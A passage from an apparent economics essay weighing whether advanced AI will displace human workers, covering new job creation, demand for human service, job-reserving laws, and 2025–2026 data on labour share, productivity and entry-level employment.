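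Displacement can be ruled out altogether only if some task stays with people for ever and the economy cannot grow without it. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes the second condition, because a constant elasticity below one makes every task essential. Professional sport is another of their examples of lasting human work, and if people always had to do it, the formula implies that it would eventually hold back steel production. Restrepo's model is more realistic, because it allows for supplementary work that people keep doing without limiting anything else. Bayesian Investor similarly accepts that sport and dementia care might resist automation, but doubts that growth depends on them.

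Even a permanent bottleneck might help only a few people. In the model, everyone is equally good at the remaining tasks, so the whole workforce can move into them. If the last essential task were, say, negotiating delicate business deals, most people might not be able to do it well enough to be paid.

Slow growth would not protect workers either if something other than human labour were causing it. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. In that case growth could stay modest even after machines had replaced most workers, and the high returns that Jones expects weak links to earn would go to the owners of land and power stations.

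## New kinds of work, and work people want from other people

The weak links Jones describes are mostly jobs that people do today. Workers might also move into jobs that do not exist yet, or provide services that customers want from a person even when a machine could do them. New jobs protect workers only until machines can learn them as quickly as people. Demand for human service could last longer, because a better machine would not satisfy it, but it might support only a small part of the workforce.

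### New tasks since 1940

Automation has left people with plenty to do partly because technology keeps creating work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe how machines displace workers from old tasks while new tasks bring workers back into production. They call the second effect the reinstatement effect. In the simplest task model, labour's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 20 tasks out of 100 and inventors add 25 that only people can do, people do 45 out of 125, and the labour share rises from 20 to 36 per cent.

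The two effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, a weaker reinstatement effect, and slower productivity growth.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new work using the reference books that American census staff use to look up the job titles people write on their forms. Staff add a title once enough people use it. Fingernail technicians were added in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. By this measure, about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work added since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers. MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* gives a figure of about 85 per cent for health aides and similar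 staff.

These numbers are approximate. The census does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if 60 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 60 per cent of its workers were in new work. They checked this against the complete records for 1940 and found that the number of workers in new titles rose less than proportionally with the number of new titles, so the method may overstate the amount of new work. Many new titles also describe specialised versions of old activities, such as "sommelier", which the census added in 2010, long after people began pouring wine for a living.

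Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and products. A patent for sorting post automatically resembles a mail handler's tasks, while one for strengthening fingernails resembles what a nail technician sells. Occupations gained jobs and new job titles when patents improved what they produced, but lost jobs and gained no new titles when patents automated their tasks. New work also appeared where demand rose for other reasons, such as an ageing population, and appeared more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports.

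The kind of new work has changed too. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was middle-paid factory and office work. Since then, it has been mainly in the professions for graduates and in low-paid services for everyone else. Automation has also reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while the benefit from patents that improve workers' output has not grown. Autor and colleagues tentatively suggest that automation "may be pulling ahead in this race".

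### Why AGI could take the new tasks as well

People got these jobs because no machine could do them at the time. When householders began to put solar panels on their roofs, somebody had to learn to wire them, and only people could. According to the first premise of the displacement argument, this will not always be true. Once AGI exists, machines may well learn a new task sooner than people, because a developer can copy what one system has learned to all the others, while each electrician has to be trained separately.

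In the example above, if machines did the 25 new tasks, people would do 20 of the 125 tasks and the labour share would fall to 16 per cent. The census could not have recorded many such cases, because a task that machines do from the start never becomes anyone's job title. Autor and colleagues accept that automation may create new tasks for machines, but they could not measure those tasks.

Economists often dismiss fears about the end of work as the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, agree that this is a fallacy, because lower wages make it profitable to hire displaced workers for other work. But like Barnett, they warn that these wages might be too low to live on, so the displacement argument is compatible with an endless supply of new jobs.

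Before AGI arrives, new tasks do protect workers, but they appear slowly. If new work grew from nothing to 60 per cent of employment in 78 years, it gained less than 0.8 percentage points a year. Davidson's ten-year rollout would automate 7.5 percentage points of tasks a year, about ten times as fast. The comparison is rough because job titles are not the same as tasks, and AI might help people invent new occupations more quickly, though they would still have to train for them. Against full automation, the objection amounts to doubting premise 1.

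### Wanting a person, or wanting a better service

The preference for human service is a stronger objection, because it could hold even if premise 1 were true. But customers who choose a person today may only want a skill that machines still lack. Finding out whether they want a person as such would require offering them a machine that did the job equally well and seeing whether they still paid more for the human.

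*Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experiment that separates demand for quality from a preference for human designers. Participants design simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and the AI also designs games by itself. Other participants try a game, then bid real money to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic game it came from. Only some bidders know whether a person or an AI designed the game. Suppose that bidders who don't know offer 50 cents for the human games and 40 for the AI ones, while bidders who do know offer 55 and 35. Quality would explain 10 cents of the second group's 20-cent gap, and a preference for human designers would explain the other 10.

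Chess is the clearest example of people preferring a human, however good the machine becomes. Computers have long played better than any human, yet people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch bots, as Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes.

Therapy is harder to classify. A patient who wants to stop having panic attacks is paying for a result, and would have good reason to switch to an AI that achieved it more often. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and most parents presumably would not. A lonely patient may instead want another person to know them and care what happens to them. Many patients probably want both, so AI could take over much of a therapist's work but not all of it.

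Defendants, unlike customers, do not choose who provides the service. Korinek and Juelfs think artificial judges could be more accurate and humane than human ones, with less bias and inconsistency. A defendant might prefer such a judge, but other citizens may feel that only a human should have the right to send someone to prison. They can act on that feeling only through the law, since there is no market in which to pay extra for a human judge.

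Pay for this work depends on why customers prefer a person. If a machine merely lacks some quality, enough compute may eventually supply it, and the cost of that compute limits what a person can charge. There is no such limit when customers will accept only a person, so pay can rise as they get richer. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can always make up for the missing human touch, which seems plausible for most of medicine but wrong for chess.

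He does expect people to keep much of the socially intensive work, such as hospitality and live performance. This work is supplementary in his model, so growth does not depend on it, and society may prefer to use its compute for problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids. But he adds that these jobs stay human partly because so many people are available to do them, which keeps wages too low for automation to be worthwhile.

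### What people will pay for a human maker

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas begins his case for human service with Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés and then hired more baristas. The chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, better seats and hospitality persuaded customers to stay. Customers evidently wanted something the automated cafés had lost, but they might also accept an equally welcoming machine.

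Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran experiments in which people bid real money for art prints, varying what they told bidders about the role of AI and the number of copies. When there was only one copy instead of many, bids rose by 44 per cent if a person had made the print but by only 21 per cent if AI had. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that bidders also valued a single human-made print much more than a single AI-made one, and that making 500 copies removed much of the human print's value. He thinks people see anything made by AI as endlessly reproducible, however few copies exist.

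These bidders wanted, in part, to own something that others could not. In another experiment, by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group could not get it. Machine owners could exploit this desire too by limiting what they sell, though the art experiment suggests that they would gain less from doing so.

Labelling experiments give better evidence that some people care about the maker and not only the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed people the same paintings under different labels. People liked a painting less, and thought it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when it was labelled as made by AI. Ratings fell even among people who said they could not tell human and AI works apart. Researchers suggest that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker,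 and the maker's capacity to have experiences.

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for work by AI. This is much weaker evidence than the bids, because survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and someone who would pay one per cent more counts the same as someone who would pay double.

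Nearly all of this evidence concerns art, which is a small part of the economy. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs people would pay to keep human. He suggests asking customers what they would pay for a service in which machines do everything except one task. For example, patients could say how much more they would pay for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and comfort them after machines had done the rest. Until somebody collects such data for nursing, teaching and childcare, the experiments on art show only that the preference exists.

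### How large a human sector could become

The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people's preference for human work and company to support a whole economy. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will still want lovers, company and status, and that nobody will impress a partner with a perfect present that any robot could make. He also thinks AI art will make human art more valuable. As evidence of current tastes, he notes that Sora, an app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps in which people mostly post their own material. The ranking is weak evidence about the long run, since later AI video could be far more entertaining.

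His argument about shared experience is better. An AI chatbot gives each user a separate answer, whereas thousands of people can listen to the same podcast and talk about it afterwards. AI could also make one programme for everybody, but listeners might not become as attached to an AI presenter. A few presenters or sports stars can serve an enormous audience, though, so a human sector that employed most people would have to consist mainly of work that one person does for a few others at a time, such as nursing, teaching and waiting at tables.

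Imas calls work of this kind the "relational sector", and counts nearly 50 million American jobs, roughly three in ten, in education, care, hospitality and similar services. He expects the sector to grow because people spend a larger share of their money on such services as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. When farm machinery made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and Imas thinks that when AI makes goods cheap, people will spend more on services provided by other people. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but does not expect it to approach zero.

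His count includes everyone in these industries, even workers such as dishwashers, whose jobs diners may not mind a machine doing. Trammell, who wrote the Forethought essay, uses a much narrower measure. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and their wages come to less than 0.6 per cent.

Trammell also shows how a mild preference for human work could, in principle, give workers nearly all income. In one version of his model, a person's satisfaction is

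N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N is the most satisfaction that the existing range of machine-made goods could ever provide. The table shows the share of spending that goes to human services when L stays at 1.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Share if nobody invents new products (N stays at 1) | Share if new products keep pace (N equals K) |
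|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

Without new products, people soon have all the machine-made goods they want. The price of those goods collapses, and almost all spending goes to human services. If inventors keep adding new products, people continue to want machine-made goods, and the share of spending on human services shrinks.

Trammell thinks new products will probably keep pace. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones. He made the same point in reply to Imas. The rich have apparently spent more than the poor on human service since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of income going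 to performers is still close to zero.

Time also limits the demand for human service. People who spend an evening at a concert can't spend it on other entertainment, so they give up more by going as machine-made entertainment improves. Trammell expects that rich passengers who prefer driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a driver even if the ride were free.

Trammell's historical argument seems right about singers, but they are a narrow example. Nursing and teaching have survived far better. He attributes this mainly to machines being unable to do those jobs, and nobody can yet tell how much of the demand for human workers would remain if machines could. Even a very small share of that demand could support good wages if the economy grew enough, as Hanson showed algebraically.

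### Who pays for the human services

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep only because customers want a human, and they doubt there will be enough of these jobs. Customers would have to be able to tell a person from a machine, which may be difficult. A robot priest, for example, could make small deliberate mistakes to pass as human. *Beauty Is Human* reports that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it, which supports their doubt. Honest labelling could help. Customers would also have to keep preferring people after machines had built up a better record, and have enough income to pay for human work.

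That income would have to come largely from outside the human sector. Patel pointed out to Imas that only human beings care whether a barista is human, and that they also buy machine-made goods, so money keeps leaving the human sector. Suppose the owners of machines receive $900 and everybody spends a tenth of their income on human services. The owners' spending pays $90 in wages. The workers spend $9 of that on each other's services, which becomes more wages, and so on until wages total $100. If the owners' income grew tenfold, so would wages. If it disappeared, the human sector would shrink to nothing, because workers would spend only a tenth of their pay on one another.

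The calculation is the same whether the owners spend the $900 themselves or a government taxes it and gives it to people with the same spending habits. Either way, the human sector could employ everyone who wanted a job. If these workers all stopped, people would lose their carers and musicians, but the machines would still make $900 worth of goods. Machines would therefore have displaced human labour even though most people had jobs.

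There would also be winners and losers among workers. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an emerging consensus that relationships will be what is left when machines can do everything else, and asks how people will get the jobs that depend on them. A shy accountant can make a living today by being good with figures, but might struggle to attract customers who were paying for human warmth.

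### Jobs that the law keeps for people

A government can reserve work for people whether or not customers prefer a human. In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records. Licensing protects a profession only if customers cannot get much the same service under another name, and the Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. It may well not cover a resident who talks about her troubles to a general-purpose chatbot.

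Liability rules that make a doctor or an engineer personally responsible for a decision could also keep people in work. But they may require a person's signature without saving many jobs. If one engineer can check and sign the plans that twenty used to draw, the firm needs only one. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an extreme case in which production cannot start until a worker presses a switch each morning. Labour is then essential, but additional workers add so little that the market wage can still be below subsistence.

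If a law reserved certain jobs for humans at every firm, no firm could legally undercut the others by automating those jobs, so competition would not by itself break down the law. The third premise of the displacement argument, that competition will lead firms to adopt the machines, might therefore not hold for reserved jobs. Firms would still have a reason to lobby against the law, and that reason would grow stronger as machines became cheaper and better. The harm to the public might also grow. If driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers, a law that reserved driving for humans would lead to more deaths.

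Foreign competition puts more pressure on rules that reserve jobs for people when the work can be done abroad. A night nurse has to be at the bedside, but a hospital can send scans to a country where AI is allowed to read them. A country that insisted on human workers in its export industries would lose customers to countries that did not. Restrepo's model suggests that these rules will last longest in supplementary work, where they hardly slow growth. Reserving bottleneck work for people would reduce output by more every year, because a fixed number of workers would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

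Public office is the easiest work to reserve for people, because a country does not lose its parliament or its courts to a cheaper foreign supplier. But rivalry between governments could still lead officials to hand their decisions to AI. A minister who takes days to reach a decision that a rival's AI reaches in seconds will be tempted to approve whatever the ministry's own AI recommends. The minister would keep the post, as the law requires, while AI did most of the job.

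## What the economic data show so far

Employment figures alone cannot show whether AI has begun to displace workers, because laws that reserve jobs for people would keep employment high even if AI did most of the work. Displacement should also affect wages, productivity and interest rates, and economists now have about four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What each hypothesis predicts

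There are three hypotheses to compare. AI may be an ordinary technology that raises output slowly, as electricity did. A slow takeoff may have begun, with machines already displacing some workers. Or a fast takeoff may be a few years away, in which case little would have changed yet.

| | AI is an ordinary technology | A slow takeoff has begun | A fast takeoff is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages | Rise about as fast as productivity | Rise more slowly than output, and may fall later | Little change yet |
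| Employment | Shifts between occupations | Falls first in jobs that AI can do | Little change yet |
| Labour share | Falls no faster than before | Falls faster than before | Little change yet |
| Productivity growth | Stays near 2% a year | Climbs well above 2% a year | Little change yet |
| Real interest rates | Little change | Rise | Rise only if investors expect the takeoff |

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. If machines could do more of the work, a new machine would earn more, and firms would pay higher interest to borrow the money for it. People who expected to be much richer in ten years would also have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. This second effect depends only on expectations, so real interest rates could rise before AI had changed anything else. They are the only item in the table that could give early warning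 of a fast takeoff, though heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

The labour share is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. If the weak links that Jones describes were already holding growth back, workers' share of income should be rising, unless firms were automating new tasks fast enough to offset this.

### The Takeoff Tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is the most systematic attempt to watch for these changes. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and renamed it the Transformation Tracker in the summer. It follows 12 American statistics that should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth. Three come from a list of six that Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab left out another of his signs, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. The ratio would rise if firms built data centres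 long before these produced much, but it would eventually fall if machines drove growth by themselves.

To grade a statistic, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far and for how long it tends to stray from that line. They then simulate many histories in which the trend stops in 2010 and the statistic fluctuates around its 2010 level. If the average for the latest year is higher than 95 per cent of the simulations, they call it strong evidence of a transformation. An average higher than 80 to 95 per cent of them is mild evidence, one in the bottom 20 per cent is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

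In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded two statistics as strong evidence, three as mild and seven as neutral. In its July update, the lab changed its grade for real interest rates from neutral to mild.

| Grade in July 2026 | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
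| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity (growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff in either month. Trammell, who works on the tracker, wrote that these data still showed little sign of a rapid wave of automation.

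A statistic can also be graded "strong" just by continuing to rise at its old pace, because the simulations stop the trend in 2010. The lab chose this deliberately, since it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both statistics graded strong began rising before modern AI and have continued to rise. If all 12 statistics had shown no overall trend since 2010 and had varied independently, two or three would probably still be graded mild or strong by chance. Six received those grades, but three of the six measure computers and software in slightly different ways, so they are likely to rise together.

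Apart from capital's share of income, the statistics graded as raised mostly measure what goes into AI, such as software, computers, electricity and the cost of borrowing. Growth in output and productivity, which would show what AI produces, is still graded neutral. We would expect this pattern early in a takeoff, but also in an investment bubble.

### Capital's share along a whole supply chain

Two of the tracker's statistics are directly relevant to whether production still needs people. They measure how much of the money spent on a product goes to the owners of capital after every supplier has been paid.

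Suppose a robot sells for $100. The company that assembles it pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $10 in wages, keeps $40 for its owners and buys nothing. Capital's share along the whole chain is 70 per cent, although the assembler's own accounts show only $30 going to capital. If the share reached 100 per cent for robots and everything used to make them, machines would be making more machines without paid human work, and growth would no longer depend on labour.

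The lab calculates this share for electronics manufacturing and tracks the highest share in any American industry. The electronics share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share is below its peak from earlier this century. The forum essay that compared labour with land complained that nobody had seriously measured how much labour the AI supply chain uses. These figures partly fill that gap, and they suggest that people in the chain still receive about as much of each dollar as they used to.

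A rise in capital's share would have been ambiguous, because a chipmaker that doubled its prices would increase that share without replacing any workers. The lack of a rise is harder to explain away, but American statistics may miss part of the supply chain because so much AI hardware comes from abroad. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. If factories in Asia were beginning to build servers with hardly any workers, the tracker might not show it.

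### The fall in labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour's share of American business output at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The next release put it at 52.7 per cent for the third quarter. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income generated in the country, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

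In both measures, the share of income that does not go to labour includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so owners do not keep all of it. Computers need replacing much sooner than buildings, so when firms invest in computers instead of buildings, the measured labour share can fall even if owners end up no richer.

Most of the decline in labour's share of business output happened before AI could have caused it. The share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The annual changes listed in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St Louis Fed's database, imply that it was below 54 per cent by mid-2025, so about ten of the eleven percentage points had been lost by then. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker trade unions and the movement of well-paid factory work abroad.

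The share fell by 1.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, faster than the average of about 0.7 per cent a year since 2000. This matches the prediction in the slow-takeoff column, but one year is a short period for a statistic that fluctuates. Even at the faster rate, the share would take more than forty years to halve.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the falling labour share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and cutbacks by firms that had hired too many people in the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated income in fewer companies, and that the labour share could fall below 50 per cent if this continues.

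The cause matters because, as Autor and Kausik showed, automation can lower the labour share while raising pay, whereas greater market power lowers both. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP in the second quarter, which is consistent with greater market power, though successful automation could also raise profits. In the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.4 per cent but real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent. Some of this gap probably came from higher oil prices, which reduce what wages can buy without changing what workers produce.

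### How AI investment could lower the demand for workers

AI could reduce labour's share of income before it replaces any workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on AI is taking investment away from almost every other part of the economy, especially housing and manufacturing. Data centres are expensive and employ very few people. Suppose $1 billion could build either a factory with 500 workers or a data centre with 50. Choosing the data centre means 450 fewer jobs, even if its AI never replaces a worker.

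Krugman expects this to slow wage growth, and perhaps reduce real wages, but not to cause mass unemployment. There is some evidence that AI is crowding out other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* concludes that data-centre spending is pushing interest rates up, but that lower housing investment has offset this for now. That offset may also be why the tracker shows only a mild rise in rates.

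Building the data centres does create jobs, however. A manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that data centres were keeping construction and manufacturing out of recession, according to Roytburg. Those construction jobs will last only as long as the boom, and the finished data centres will employ few people. Krugman's effect should also fade if investment returns to factories and houses, whereas a fall in the labour share caused by machines learning to do people's jobs would not. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, even when AI is the cause.

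### Productivity growth

Output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But single quarters vary a lot. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years and about the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

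The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks that AI has begun to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The American government had just revised its count of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, so fewer people than expected had produced the year's output. Brynjolfsson thinks that firms see little gain at first, while they spend years buying new technology and reorganising around it, and then enter a "harvest phase" in which the gains appear.

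The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, answers that the excitement about productivity rests more on expectations than on the data so far. The later figures mostly support this view. Growth of 2.4 per cent in the latest year is good, but growth in the United States has often been as high without AI. Weak hiring also raises productivity whatever its cause, so the figures would look the same if, as Daco suggests, firms were hiring less because they had taken on too many people in the pandemic.

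### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change in employment so far is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models.

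| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–40 | +11% |
| Aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has hardly changed.

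Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that aren't written down. Records of how people use Claude fit this explanation. Jobs for young workers declined in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, and were flat or rising where users mostly work alongside it. Hanson's model predicts this mixture, with computers replacing some people and helping others.

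The effect on total employment is still small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the related sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. Even if they had lost a fifth of all their jobs, not just a fifth of those exposed to AI, total employment would be about 1.5 per cent lower.

The 19 per cent figure may also exaggerate the loss. If programming and care work would each have employed 1,000 young people, but 100 of the would-be programmers become care assistants instead, programming has 900 young workers and care work has 1,100. Programming then has 18 per cent fewer than care work, although nobody is out of work. This cannot be the whole explanation, because total employment of the young fell while that of every older group grew. But part of the growth in less exposed jobs could come from people who were unable to get more exposed ones.

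The study also does not prove that AI caused the decline, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that need similar education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. With the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline is not statistically significant until 2024, so AI probably did not cause the earlier fall.

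Rising interest rates are one rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, because they hit technology firms hard. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affected employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell most in jobs exposed to AI. The gap between exposed jobs and others has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

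Something besides AI seems to be reducing employment among young women. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell over the past year by 5.4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but also by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Employment of men the same age fell by 3.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

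### Denmark, and comparisons between firms

Comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't is a better way to isolate its effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for Denmark by linking surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect.

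They compared changes in earnings between people who took up chatbots and people who did not. If users' pay had risen by 5 per cent and other workers' by 3 per cent, they would have attributed the difference of 2 percentage points to chatbots, assuming that pay would otherwise have grown equally in both groups. In fact they found no difference in earnings or recorded hours after two years, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for early adopters and for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

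Chatbots changed what people worked on, and some users moved to other occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the economist Robert Solow's observation in 1987 that computers had spread through offices without any visible effect on productivity.

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States, but it is no stronger at firms that encourage staff to use AI. If AI were causing the decline, one would expect it to be worst at those firms. Employers might still hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do that work soon, or because they have lost customers to rivals that use AI, and this comparison would not detect either effect.

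Other researchers disagree about the same questions. The Stanford lab's review includes these findings:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that American firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that did not, and removed AI-exposed tasks from their advertisements for junior jobs.
- Lambert and Schindler also find less junior hiring in exposed jobs, but can explain it by remote work.
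- The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment.
- Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, find that employment *grew* in the more exposed sectors.

Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that a language model can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their result holds when they account for it. Comparisons between firms have a different weakness, which is that the firms that adopt AI are not a random sample. A company that had already decided to shrink might buy AI to help it manage with fewer people, and a comparison would then make the job cuts look like an effect of AI.

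AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring since 2024, though nobody has measured how much. There is no good evidence that it has reduced total employment. The Danish research is the most carefully designed, but it covers workers who used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less on their own than today's AI agents.

### Why capable AI has changed so little

These effects are small compared with what AI can do on tests of paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, AI does tasks like those professionals do for a living, and experts compare its results with a professional's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in 2025 AI did as well as the professionals or better almost half the time, and that models have improved a great deal since. They also cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used AI.

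A test task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, while much of a real job is finding out what somebody wants. Reliability matters even more. Suppose a report takes a professional four hours to write and one hour to check, and AI can draft it in minutes. The table shows how much time the AI saves if the professional has to write the report by hand whenever the draft is unacceptable.

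| Share of AI drafts that are acceptable | Average hours of human work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 0% |
| 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 65% |
| Nearly all, so nobody checks | 0 | 100% |

At 25 per cent the AI is useless, and at 50 per cent it helps modestly. At 90 per cent the firm needs about a third of the staff, and once it stops checking the AI's work it needs none. The AI may improve steadily, but most of the effect on jobs comes late.

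Shallow use also makes any gains hard to see in productivity statistics. Suppose half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and save a third of that time. The economy then saves about 1.7 per cent of its working hours. Spread over three years, that adds less than 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is smaller than the difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that AI use at work has generally risen, though some recent surveys show a fall. It also reports a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in four countries, in which the gap between current use and the use firms expect in three years is relatively large for robots and driverless vehicles.

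Accounting is another reason the AI boom adds little to GDP. When an American company imports a server, statisticians add it to GDP as investment and subtract it as an import, so the net effect is zero until the server produces something.

These data are compatible with a slow takeoff. Beginners' jobs would go first, as they seem to be doing, and the effects would spread to experienced workers as AI became more reliable and firms reorganised around it. Productivity growth would climb over several years, starting with the harvest Brynjolfsson describes.

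The same figures could appear before a fast takeoff. AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. If developers kept their best systems for that research, as Davidson thought they might, the AI that most firms used would stay in the upper rows of the table until a much more reliable system went on sale. Investment would be high and productivity ordinary, as they are now. Real interest rates should help distinguish the two cases, but their recent rise is small, and borrowing for data centres could explain it even if no one expects a takeoff.

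Official statistics would also be slow to show a sudden change, so a three-month takeoff could be over before it appeared in them. The first labour-share figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out in November, and the government did not correct its count of the jobs added in 2025 until the following February.

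## Income and influence when most people do not work

Many people might already need an income that did not come from a job by the time official statistics confirmed that machines had taken over most work. They could get it from things they owned, or from the owners of the machines, mostly through taxes. Either way, they would need courts and governments to continue honouring their claims, so their income would depend partly on how much influence they kept.

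### Why fortunes have limited themselves so far

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) to work out who would own what under full automation. They start from Piketty's argument that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. America's largest university endowments, for example, earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010.

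Trammell and Patel think this process has limited itself until now because machines need workers. When the rich accumulate more machines, each machine earns less and wages rise. Under full automation, an extra robot needs no worker, so its return doesn't have to fall and this correction stops.

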